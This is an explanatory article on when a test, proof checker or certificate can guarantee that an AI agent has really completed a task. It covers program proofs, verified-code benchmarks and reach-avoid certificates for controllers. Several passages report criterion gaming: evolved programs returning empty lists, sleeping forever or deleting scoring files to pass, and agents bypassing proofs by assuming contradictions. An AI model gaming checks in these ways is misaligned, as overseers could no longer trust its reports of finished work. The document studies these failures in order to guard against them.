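# When a Proxy Completion Criterion Guarantees That an AI Agent Has Done the Task

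## What it means for a criterion to guarantee completion

A proxy completion criterion is a condition that people check in place of a task's real goal to decide whether the task is done. A programmer who wants software that behaves properly accepts a bug fix because a test suite passes. A mathematician who wants a true theorem accepts one because a proof checker, a program that inspects every step of a formal proof, reports no error. On a long project, the criterion is often a list of milestones. People use such criteria because checking the goal directly is slow, expensive or impossible.

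Using a proxy criterion in place of the task itself matters more when an AI agent does the work, because the person who assigned it may never watch the work and may learn only that the check passed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe an agent as a language model inside a control loop, with an interface to act through, stored state and a set of permissions.

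### Goal, criterion and gap

An *outcome* is everything the agent leaves behind when it stops: its output, the state of the files and accounts it touched, and the time it used. The *goal* is the set of outcomes that the person who assigned the task would count as done. The *criterion* is the checkable condition, and the outcomes that pass it also form a set.

An outcome that meets the goal and passes the criterion is a true completion that the check accepts. A *false pass* is an outcome that passes the criterion without meeting the goal, and a *false fail* is one that meets the goal but doesn't pass the criterion. The *gap* is the set of false passes that this particular agent can produce.

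A criterion guarantees completion when the gap is empty. Writing C for the outcomes that pass, R for those within the agent's reach and G for the goal, the condition is

C ∩ R ⊆ G.

Whether a criterion guarantees completion depends on R as well as C. A *sufficient* criterion, which only true completions pass (C ⊆ G), guarantees completion for any agent. A criterion that is not sufficient can still guarantee completion for an agent with limited powers, if the agent cannot reach any of its false passes.

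A *necessary* criterion is one that every true completion passes (G ⊆ C), though other outcomes may pass too. Passing a sufficient criterion shows that the task is done, and failing a necessary one shows that it is not. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives the standard example, in which the task is to write a program that computes some function and the test runs the program on a finite selection of inputs. The test is necessary because every correct program passes. It is not sufficient, because a program that stores the tested answers in a lookup table and returns a wrong default value for some other input also passes.

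A criterion can be sufficient and still useless, as when nothing can pass it. Sunehag also points out that raising the pass mark of a sufficient criterion leaves it sufficient, since this can only shrink the set of outcomes that pass. But a stricter mark produces more false fails. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an ordinary false fail from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. If a task requires a script without specifying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, a good script saved elsewhere fails. Another of Anthropic's examples is harder to classify. The model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test because it found a loophole in an airline's policy and got a simulated customer a better result than the test allowed for. That is a false fail if the customer's wishes define the goal. An airline that wrote the policy to prevent such bookings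 might disagree, and examining the outcome wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

Both kinds of error affect any measured success rate. In Sunehag's formalism, the probability of passing minus the probability of reaching the goal equals the probability of a false pass minus the probability of a false fail. So an agent that passes on 70% of runs, with false passes on 12% of runs and false fails on 2%, reaches the goal on 60%. Even an accurate pass rate does not guarantee that a given pass is correct. If false passes and false fails each occurred on 10% of runs, they would cancel and the pass rate would equal the true success rate, but one in seven passes would still be false.

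### Sorting a list

Suppose the request is to sort the list [3, 1, 2], and the criterion is that the output is in ascending order. The list [1, 2, 3] passes. So does the empty list, which has no two elements in the wrong order.

Adding the condition "same length as the input" rules out the empty list but still admits [0, 0, 0], in which no element is smaller than the one before it. Adding "a rearrangement of the input" rules that out too, provided the check counts repeats. A check that only tested whether the same values occur would accept [1, 1, 2] for the input [2, 1, 2]. With repeats counted, only the correct output passes, because a list of numbers has exactly one ascending rearrangement. The rearrangement condition also makes the length condition redundant.

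*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by breeding variants and favouring those that pass more tests. Evaluators at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was sorted. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests.

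The repaired criterion guarantees only that the output is correct. A program passes even if it takes a week to sort three numbers, or if it also deletes the user's photographs. A program that never stops gives the checker no output to examine. Computer scientists say that a proof establishes total correctness if it rules this out, and partial correctness if it doesn't. When experimenters capped the processor time that a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no processor time. Anyone who cares about time or side effects has to include them in the criterion or restrict the agent so that it can't cause problems there.

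A criterion that is not sufficient can still guarantee completion if the agent's actions are limited enough. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the agent can only swap two elements at a time. Every outcome it can reach is a rearrangement of the original list, so "ascending order" guarantees completion. If the agent can also delete elements, it could pass the same check without completing the task. A guarantee that depends on the agent's limits must therefore be reassessed whenever the agent receives a new tool or permission. In practice, the tools may well arrive before that reassessment. Zhu and Cai found that, in the systems they reviewed, the evidence for a wider range of actions was often more direct than the evidence for better verification and containment.

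A checker that has the input and output can fully verify that one list has been sorted. But if the task is to write a program that sorts any list, the criterion has to cover infinitely many inputs, and testing the program on a few of them can't rule out a lookup table like Sunehag's.

### "Sound" and "complete"

Research papers usually call these properties "soundness" and "completeness", but different papers use the words in opposite senses. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification (a precise statement of what a program must do) sound when it admits only behaviours the user intended, and complete when it admits every behaviour the user intended. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound when it admits everything the program does, and complete when it admits nothing else.

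The two papers therefore give opposite labels to the same defect, a specification that is too weak. Dai and colleagues discuss a task that asks for the last position at which a list steps down, or −1 if it never does. One faulty specification also accepts −1 for lists that do step down, and they call it complete but unsound. Huang and colleagues discuss a program that finds the largest element of an array. Their faulty specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, so it accepts 100 as the maximum of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. They call it sound but incomplete.

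The standards of comparison also differ. Dai and colleagues compare the specification with what the user wanted, while Huang and colleagues compare it with an existing program, which may itself be wrong. Checking which set a definition of soundness places inside which other set is safer than relying on the word "sound". "Sufficient" here means what Dai and colleagues and Sunehag call "sound".

### Why searching for a pass makes rare gaps matter

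False passes may make up a tiny fraction of all outcomes and still dominate the results, because an agent that can try again does not stop at a typical outcome. It stops at one that passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt is correct, τ the chance that the checker accepts a correct attempt, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability *a* = τ*p*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the system makes *N* independent attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random, it submits a correct answer with probability

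(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

As the number of attempts grows, the second factor, the chance that at least one passes, approaches 1. More attempts don't change the first factor, the share of passes that are true, so the chance of success levels off at that share.

Suppose a checker accepts every correct attempt and only 1% of wrong ones. On a task that the agent solves half the time, 99% of passes are true. On a task that it solves once in a hundred attempts, wrong attempts so outnumber correct ones that about half of the passes are false. On this harder task, the chance of submitting a false pass rises from about 1% with a single attempt to about 43% with a hundred, even though the checker is the same. Iyengar also shows that the success lost to wrongly accepted answers is at most *N* times *f*, so a checker can look flawless in a small trial and fail badly once the agent has a large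 budget.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect in mathematical reasoning. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted, with the problems grouped by how many attempts the model had needed before an answer passed. The experts rejected 28% of the accepted answers when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models also judged the answers. Their rejection rates rose with the number of attempts too, but were much lower, at most 24% in the hardest group. An answer that passes only after many attempts therefore deserves more suspicion, and a second AI judge may not catch enough of the errors.

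Minimizing work, like making repeated attempts, can lead an agent to pass the criterion without meeting the goal. Sunehag considers an agent that passes with the least possible work. Every such pass misses the goal exactly when the least work needed to pass is less than the least work needed to both pass and meet the goal. For example, returning an empty list takes no comparisons, whereas sorting takes some, so minimizing comparisons leads to the false pass. The agent need not intend to deceive, and GenProg did not.

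If a criterion is sufficient, *f* is zero, the ratio *a*/*s* is 1, and every pass is correct, however hard the task or long the search. This is the practical advantage of a guarantee over a very good check. But *f* is zero in practice only if the criterion is still sufficient when someone runs it on real data.

### From the request to the pass

Four links connect what a person wants with a checker's verdict, and a pass guarantees completion only if all of them hold:

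intention → specification → checker → record → state of the world.

The specification has to match what the person meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which could mean [1, 2, 3, 4] or, if every repeated number should go, [1, 3, 4]. No program can certify this match on its own because, as Dai and colleagues note, only the user knows the intended behaviour.

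The checker has to enforce the specification. If the specification requires ascending order but the checker compares numbers as text, it will accept [10, 9], because the character 1 comes before the character 9. A checker can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes two separate assumptions, neither of which implies the other, about a checker that uses random choices. The first is that it leans clearly towards acceptance or rejection on every case, and the second is that what it accepts is correct.

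The checker must also take its evidence from the right files, logs or messages, and the agent must not have altered them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes another experiment, in which a program's score depended on how closely its output matched target text stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave perfect marks to it and its peers.

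Lastly, the record has to match the world. When an agent says it has booked a flight, Anthropic advises evaluators to look for the reservation in the database instead. In a simulated test the database is the world, but a real traveller needs a seat on the plane, and the database is only a record of it. Zhu and Cai therefore reserve the word "verifiable" for cases where evidence outside the model's own account can establish success, compliance with policy and important side effects.

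If each of the four links held in 99% of passes, the task would be done in at least 96% of passes, because the four 1% failure rates can add up to at most 4%. This bound applies only if the failure rates don't rise. An agent that searches for ways to pass needs only one weak link to pass without doing the task, and its search raises the share of passes in which that link fails.

A proof usually establishes only part of a guarantee. Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof of correctness relates a program to a model of the world and leaves open whether the model fits the world. His example was a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. The signals were real, but the designers had not foreseen them, so proving the software correct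 against their model would not have prevented the false alarm.

More recent work on agents states this dependence as an explicit premise. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves that a group of agents reaches only correct final decisions if it justifies each piece of work, accounts for all the work required and finishes properly, and if the validator that certifies the work is adequate for that kind of task. The agents cannot satisfy this last condition through their own conduct.

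## Proving that a program meets its specification

A proof can cover every input, rather than just the few used in a test. This is possible because the proof is about the program's text, which is finite even when the possible inputs are not. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the method to papers by Alan Turing (1949), Robert Floyd (1967) and Tony Hoare (1969).

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

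A *precondition* is a condition that must be true before a program starts, and a *postcondition* is one that must be true when it stops. Together they make up the simplest kind of specification. For a program that divides one whole number *a* by another, *b*, the precondition could be that *a* ≥ 0 and *b* > 0. The postcondition is that the program leaves a quotient *q* and a remainder *r* with

*a* = *q*·*b* + *r* and 0 ≤ *r* < *b*.

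Only one pair of whole numbers satisfies the postcondition. If two pairs did, their remainders would differ by a multiple of *b*, which is impossible for two different numbers between 0 and *b* − 1. So the postcondition is a sufficient criterion for having divided *a* by *b*. Without the requirement that *r* < *b*, "0, remainder 17" would be accepted as the answer to 17 divided by 5.

Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, draws a program as a flowchart and attaches a condition to every connection between commands. For each command, one proves that if the condition on the way in is true, the condition on the way out will be true. Together, these proofs show by induction on the number of commands executed that any run that starts with the program's precondition true and stops will end with its postcondition true.

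Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, applied the idea to program text, with a rule for each kind of statement. The rule for assignment works backwards from the condition that must be true afterwards, replacing the variable with the expression assigned to it. For *r* ≥ 0 to be true after the statement `r := r − b`, which subtracts *b* from *r*, *r* − *b* ≥ 0 must be true before it. Another rule joins two statements when the first establishes the precondition of the second. Chains of milestones use the same idea.

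Loops are harder, because the number of passes depends on the input. The solution is a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. By Hoare's rule for loops, when the loop ends, the invariant is true and the test for continuing is false. The rest of the proof can use only these two facts about the loop, so the invariant has to be strong enough to yield the postcondition.

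### Division by repeated subtraction

The following program divides *a* by *b* by subtracting *b* until less than *b* is left:

```
q := 0
r := a
while r ≥ b:
    r := r − b
    q := q + 1
```

The invariant is that *a* = *q*·*b* + *r* and *r* ≥ 0. For 17 divided by 5, the values each time the program reaches the test are:

| Passes completed | q | r | q·5 + r | Is r ≥ 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 | yes |
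| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | no |

The invariant fails in the middle of each pass, when the program has reduced *r* but not yet raised *q*. The proof still holds because the invariant only has to be true each time the program tests the loop condition.

To prove the general case, start before the first pass, when *q* = 0 and *r* = *a*. The equation then reads *a* = 0·*b* + *a*, and *r* ≥ 0 follows from the precondition. Each pass subtracts *b* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*, and

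(*q* + 1)·*b* + (*r* − *b*) = *q*·*b* + *r* = *a*,

so the equation stays true. The new remainder isn't negative, because the loop makes a pass only when *r* ≥ *b*. When the loop stops, *r* < *b*. Together with the invariant, this gives *a* = *q*·*b* + *r* and 0 ≤ *r* < *b*, which is the postcondition.

The proof must also show that the loop stops. Each pass lowers *r* by *b*, which is at least 1, and *r* never falls below 0, so the loop makes at most *a* passes. Computer scientists call a decreasing quantity like *r* a variant or a ranking function. Abate's *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) treats ranking functions and invariants as *certificates*, objects whose checked properties establish a claim, and uses the same idea for physical systems. Filliâtre's *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)* gives this division program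 with the same conditions, invariant and decreasing quantity, in a form that the verification tool Why3 can check.

A proof can catch a mistake that a test misses. Suppose the programmer writes `while r > b`. Dividing 17 by 5 still produces the same trace and the right answer. But the loop now guarantees only *r* ≤ *b* when it stops, which doesn't imply *r* < *b*, so the proof fails. To expose the mistake, a test must use a number that *b* divides exactly, such as 15 divided by 5, for which the program gives 2, remainder 5, instead of 3, remainder 0.

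### When the program never stops

If we allow *b* = 0 and divide 17 by 0, each pass subtracts 0 from *r* and adds 1 to *q*, so (*q*, *r*) takes the values (0, 17), (1, 17), (2, 17) and so on forever. The argument about the invariant still works, since 17 = *q*·0 + 17 throughout. So it is still true that if the program stops, its answer is right, but this is vacuous because the program never stops. Only the termination argument fails, because it relies on *b* > 0 to make *r* smaller on each pass.

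Hoare's original theorem about this program was the weaker kind. It covered all non-negative integers, including a divisor of zero, and Hoare described it as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. His rules give no basis for proving termination. He suggests that, apart from ruling out infinite loops, it is probably better to prove that the answer is right if the program stops, and to let the machine report when a run exceeds some limit.

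Partial correctness guarantees that a program's result meets the specification if the program terminates, so it is enough for someone who watches a particular run finish. It is a poor criterion for accepting a program that will run later on other inputs, because the program might never terminate on them. An infinite loop that does nothing is partially correct for every specification, so an agent could pass any task by submitting one.

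Floyd's method proves that a program terminates by showing that some quantity decreases at each step and can't decrease forever. The quantity can be a single number or a pair of numbers ordered like words in a dictionary. With a pair, the second number may rise whenever the first falls, which suits nested loops. Floyd noted that some useful programs can't be guaranteed to terminate, including certain procedures that search for a proof and may never find one.

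Even total correctness guarantees only that the program eventually stops, not that it stops within a useful time. Dividing 10^18 by 1 with this program takes 10^18 passes, which would last more than thirty years at a billion passes a second.

### How a verifier checks the code

Floyd pointed out that the programmer would need to annotate only the entrances and one point in each innermost loop. A verifying program could work out the remaining conditions and try to prove them. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, work along these lines. The programmer writes the precondition after the word `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures`, and adds the invariants. The verifier applies rules like Hoare's and produces *proof obligations*, logical statements that no longer mention the program. For division they are:

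- If *a* ≥ 0 and *b* > 0, then *a* = 0·*b* + *a* and *a* ≥ 0.
- If *a* = *q*·*b* + *r*, *r* ≥ 0 and *r* ≥ *b*, then *a* = (*q* + 1)·*b* + (*r* − *b*) and *r* − *b* ≥ 0.
- If *r* ≥ *b* and *b* > 0, then 0 ≤ *r* − *b* < *r*.
- If *a* = *q*·*b* + *r*, *r* ≥ 0 and *r* < *b*, then *a* = *q*·*b* + *r* and 0 ≤ *r* < *b*.

If these obligations hold for all whole numbers, the program is totally correct. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) explain in *A benchmark for vericoding* that Dafny and Verus pass such obligations to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean, a proof assistant, whoever writes the proof builds it from commands called tactics. Tan (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express.

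A rejection doesn't show that the program is wrong. If the programmer supplies only *r* ≥ 0 as the invariant, the equation needed to prove the last obligation is missing, and the verifier rejects a correct program, which is a false fail. The solver may also fail to prove an obligation that is true but difficult.

A verifier's acceptance shows only that a program met the proof obligations that were checked. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using another group's published method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those, acceptance still established that the code was well formed and would terminate, but not that its answers were right on inputs in general, because the code contained no such claim for Dafny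 to prove.

### Accepting proofs from an untrusted producer

Finding a proof can take long, inventive work, but checking one is mechanical. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula used this difference to let a computer run programs from an untrusted source. The consumer, the computer that will run the program, publishes a policy, for instance that a program must not touch memory outside its own area. The producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer works out from the program it received what must be proved, and checks that the proof establishes it. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

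The program can therefore come from an AI model whose reasoning nobody has examined. *DafnyBench* (2024) notes that there is no need to verify how a model writes code, because the model can keep trying until its output passes verification. Repeated attempts do no harm if the criterion is sufficient.

A current example is Eureka, a public service described in *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026). A user submits statements in Lean with gaps where the proofs should go, and an AI agent fills them in. A separate program then rebuilds the user's original statements in a fresh project and confirms that the agent hasn't changed them. It rejects any remaining gap and any axiom beyond three standard ones, since an agent free to add axioms could assume the result. Finally, it replays the proof in Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks each step. The guarantee depends on the user controlling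 the specification, because an agent that could rewrite it could prove something easier.

### How well current models write verified code

Such proofs were rare for a long time because they took so much work. Tan reports that published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof per line of code, and that large ones took years of expert effort.

In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on thousands of tasks that supplied a formal specification and asked for a program and a proof. Together, the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if any model solved it. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. The researchers inspected a sample of the successes and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak.

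Many of those tasks were easy. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 77 classical algorithms, such as finding shortest paths in a network, whose proofs have to track properties of a whole data structure. In results published in February 2026, no model passed Lean's check on more than 26% of the tasks. By November, Eureka had solved all 77, writing both the programs and the proofs, at an average of about nine cents per task at the model's list token prices. It used an openly available model with no special training for the task.

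Part of that improvement comes from letting Eureka's agent work longer. Zhao and colleagues allowed most models 15 rounds of repair per attempt, whereas Eureka's could take up to 10,000 turns and then start again from saved work. But the agent solved 86% of the tasks on its first attempt.

Eureka also counted any program with an accepted proof as a success. Zhao and colleagues had additionally asked a language model whether each verified program used the requested algorithm. In Dafny, this check cut Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 56% to 40%. Some of the rejected programs had bypassed the proof, for example by assuming a contradiction. Eureka's checks are designed to catch such bypasses. Other rejected programs were correct but used a simpler, often slower algorithm than the one requested, which proof checking alone does not detect.

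Other recent results on standalone tasks are similar:

- Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks. The best agent wrote and proved correct programs for 92% of the specifications that were themselves sound. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161.
- In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), general-purpose coding agents solved between 93 and 100 of 100 software verification tasks in Lean.
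- Eureka proved 188 of 189 tasks in VERINA, which supplies the program and asks only for the proof. It disproved the remaining one, whose statement lacked a precondition.

Larger programs were still harder in August 2026, when *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 code repositories to implement and prove correct. The best agent, running GPT-5.5 with a 90-minute limit, proved 87% of the specifications but finished only 27 repositories. *Vero* counted only finished repositories as successes, because each unproved specification leaves room for a bug that its proof would have ruled out. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

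For a self-contained function with a good specification, it is now realistic to require a proof from an agent before accepting its work. The specification is more likely to be the weak point than the agent's ability to write the proof.

### What the proof assumes

A proof of correctness applies to the program as its language defines it, but a real machine runs a compiled version that often calls code somebody else wrote.

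Arithmetic is the simplest place for the two to differ. Consider a program that averages two numbers by adding them and halving the sum. With unlimited integers it is easy to prove correct. On a machine whose largest number is 255, the average of 200 and 100 depends on what happens when the sum is too large. Hoare describes three possibilities:

- The operation has no result, and the program never completes.
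- The machine substitutes its largest number, and the average comes out as 127.
- The sum wraps around past zero to 44, and the average comes out as 22.

The division program is safe from overflow because *q* and *r* stay between 0 and *a*. Dafny's standard integers have no size limit, but proofs in Verus must account for the limits of Rust's number types. Bursuc and colleagues give this as one likely reason for the lower success rates in Verus.

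Hoare's rules also assume that evaluating an expression changes nothing. If the test `r ≥ b` called a function that altered *r*, the proof would no longer describe the program.

The compiler has to preserve the meaning of the code. In the experiment by Vempaty and colleagues, 209 of the 9,731 programs that Dafny accepted on one benchmark failed to compile to Python. Those failures were visible, but a compiler could also produce the wrong program without reporting an error. Lean also lets a programmer attach a second implementation to a function, which runs in place of the one the proof is about. Ye and colleagues screened submissions for misuse of this feature.

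A proof about a program that calls a library function relies on that function meeting its postcondition. If nobody has proved that it does, this is an assumption, and a bug in the function can make the proved program return a wrong answer.

The hardware has to execute instructions correctly and have enough memory for the program to finish. Hoare thought that people could eventually prove the compiler and the circuit design correct too, leaving only the reliability of the electronics in doubt. Until then, he advised that if a program depends on a particular machine's behaviour, its preconditions should list that behaviour, so that anyone who moves the program to another machine can see what to recheck.

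## Certifying that a controlled system reaches its goal

A decreasing quantity can show that a physical system will reach its goal, just as it can show that a loop will stop. Control engineers describe such a system by its *state*, the numbers that specify its situation, such as a satellite's position and velocity. A *controller*, or policy, chooses an action from the current state. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current one, the action and any disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The controller may be a neural network that nobody can interpret, as long as a certificate for it passes the check, as with a program from an untrusted producer.

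### A quantity that has to run out

Suppose a function *V* assigns every state a non-negative number and falls by at least some fixed amount ε > 0 on every step that begins outside the goal. If the system stays outside the goal for *n* steps, *V* falls by at least *n*ε. Since *V* can't drop below zero, the system must reach the goal within *V*(start)/ε steps.

Take a system whose state is a single number *x*, with

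next *x* = 0.8*x* + *w*, where |*w*| ≤ 0.1.

The controller shrinks *x* by a fifth at each step, and *w* is a disturbance that isn't known in advance. The system starts at |*x*| = 10, and the goal is |*x*| ≤ 1. Let *V* be |*x*|. The next value of *V* is at most 0.8*V* + 0.1, so each step lowers *V* by at least 0.2*V* − 0.1. Outside the goal, *V* is more than 1, so each step lowers it by more than 0.1. *V* has to fall by 9 to reach the goal, so the system arrives within 90 steps.

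This bound is crude because |*x*| falls by much more than 0.1 in the early steps. Progress is slowest when the disturbance pushes outwards at full strength at every step, which gives |*x*| = 0.5 + 9.5 × 0.8^*n* after *n* steps. That is 1.02 after 13 steps and 0.92 after 14, so the worst case is 14 steps. The system also stays in the goal region once it has entered, since from |*x*| ≤ 1 the next value is at most 0.9.

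*V* can fall at every step without the state ever reaching the goal. If |*w*| could reach 0.2, |*x*| would still fall on every step outside the goal. But a constant push of 0.2 would take the state from 10 to 8.2, then to 6.76, and on towards 1, which it would never reach because the falls shrink and add up to only 9.

### Settling, avoiding and arriving

The oldest certificate of this kind is the *Lyapunov function*. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) gives a version for systems that move continuously, in which the function is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreasing wherever the system is outside the goal. Such a function proves that the state approaches the goal over time, but it doesn't give a time by which the state will reach it. Without any disturbance, the example system goes through 10, 8, 6.4 and so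 on, and |*x*| is a Lyapunov function for the point 0, yet *x* never equals 0. If the task must finish, the goal should be a region around the point.

A *barrier function* proves that the system never enters an unsafe state. The function, *B*, is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the dynamics can't take it from zero or above to below zero. Yu and colleagues ensure this by requiring that *B* plus its rate of change be at least zero wherever *B* is at least zero. *B* can then shrink, but only more and more slowly as it nears zero, so it never becomes negative. In the example, *B* = 10 − |*x*| shows that |*x*| never exceeds 10, because whenever |*x*| is at most 10, its next value is at most 8.1.

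A barrier function doesn't show that a system is making progress toward its goal. A robot that never leaves its starting position avoids every obstacle, so a barrier function alone would be a bad criterion for completing a delivery, though a good one for checking that the delivery breaks nothing. A *reach-avoid certificate* shows both that the system reaches its goal and that it stays out of the unsafe region on the way.

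### When the disturbance is larger than the model allows

Suppose the designer measured the disturbance on calm days, but |*w*| can actually reach 0.3. If the state is 1.5 and the disturbance stays at 0.3, the next state is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.5, so the system stays there forever. If the state starts at 10, it falls towards 1.5 under the same disturbance but never goes below it. A system already in the goal can also leave it, since a state of 1 can become 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 = 1.1.

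The proof is correct, but it assumes that |*w*| never exceeds 0.1, and the system the designer built doesn't meet that assumption. Rechecking the proof would not reveal this, just as proving the software correct would not have prevented the false alarm at Thule.

The barrier function still works, because if |*x*| ≤ 10, then |*x*| is now at most 8.3 at the next step. So the system stays safe but never finishes. With |*w*| up to 0.3, it still reaches the weaker goal of |*x*| ≤ 1.6 within 20 steps and stays there. The guarantee for the original goal holds for any limit on |*w*| below 0.2. A designer who calculates this threshold along with the proof knows how large the measurement error can be before the guarantee fails.

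### Random disturbances

A fixed limit on the disturbance is often unrealistic, because a very strong gust is unlikely but possible. The alternative is to model the disturbance as random and prove that the system succeeds with at least some probability *p*. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this, the reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a continuous function *V* that meets four conditions:

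- *V* is at least 0 everywhere.
- *V* is at most 1 in every starting state.
- *V* is at least 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state.
- For some fixed ε > 0, in every state outside the target where *V* is at most 1/(1 − *p*), the average value of *V* after the next step is lower by at least ε.

If such a function exists, the system reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least *p*, from every starting state.

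For *p* = 0.95, the unsafe level 1/(1 − *p*) is 20. If each run stops when it reaches either the target or a state where *V* is at least 20, the average of *V* over all runs starts at 1 or less and never rises. At most 5% of the runs can therefore reach the unsafe level, because a larger share alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1.

The runs must also stop at some point. *V* starts at 1 or less and falls by at least ε per step on average while a run continues, so runs last at most 1/ε steps on average. Hence at least 95% of runs stop because they have reached the target. None of these runs has entered an unsafe state, since *V* is at least 20 in every unsafe state.

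In the example, suppose each push *w* is drawn independently and uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.3. The pushes average zero, so outside the goal |*x*| falls by more than 0.2 per step on average, and the system reaches the goal with probability 1. It would stay stuck at 1.5 only if every push were the largest possible. But pushes from a steady wind aren't independent, so the system can get stuck even though every push is within the range the designer modelled.

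Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, point out that the theorem also assumes the system never leaves the chosen region of states where *V* is defined, whatever the disturbance. Many systems have no region that they are certain to stay in. One remedy is to set *V* to at least 1/(1 − *p*) outside the chosen region, which amounts to counting an escape as a failure.

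They also note that a system can leave the target after reaching it. A drone that touches its landing pad and then slides off has satisfied a reach-avoid specification. If the drone must still be on the pad an hour later, the specification has to include that requirement, and proving it takes a stronger certificate. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2024) provides one for reaching the target, avoiding the unsafe states and then staying in the target. Staying forever may not be achievable. A normally distributed disturbance has no upper limit, so it can eventually push a system out of any bounded region, however reliably the system got there.

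### Learning a controller and its certificate

The function |*x*| was easy to guess. For a nonlinear system with a neural network as its controller, a suitable function is hard to find, so researchers train a second neural network to be the certificate. Žikelić and colleagues do this in a loop:

1. A learner trains the controller and the certificate together on sampled states, with a penalty wherever the certificate breaks one of its conditions.
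2. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole region of states.
3. If it finds states where they fail, it adds these counterexamples to the training data, and the learner tries again.
4. The loop ends when the verifier accepts the certificate or time runs out. Running out of time yields "unknown", not "unsafe".

The verifier lays a grid over the region and tests a slightly stricter version of the decrease condition at each grid point. The extra strictness is based on a known limit on how fast the networks and the dynamics can change from one state to the next. It is large enough that passing the test at the grid points ensures the original condition holds at the infinitely many states in between. The guarantee depends on this check and on the model of the dynamics.

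On three small simulated tasks, this method certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a linear system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding collisions. Another test began with controllers that had little training. When these controllers stayed fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the loop could also adjust the controller, it certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

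A search can fail to find a certificate even when one exists. Cao, Wang and colleagues searched for polynomial certificates for a predator-prey model and proved a success probability of at least 90%. For the same system, learning networks from counterexamples, with small networks and at most ten rounds, produced no valid certificate.

### How large a system can have a certificate

High probabilities are hard to certify because *V* must be steep, and a steep function needs a very fine grid. For 99.9999%, *V* has to rise from 1 at the start to a million at the edge of the unsafe region. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, verify probabilities that high by training the network to represent the logarithm of *V*, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14.

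The number of dimensions is a harder limit. A grid with 100 points along each axis has ten thousand points in two dimensions and a trillion in six. In February 2026, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, replaced the separate verifier with a training penalty that reaches zero only if the conditions hold throughout every cell of the grid. They certified a success probability of 95% for versions of one random process with more and more dimensions:

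| Dimensions | Cells in the grid | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

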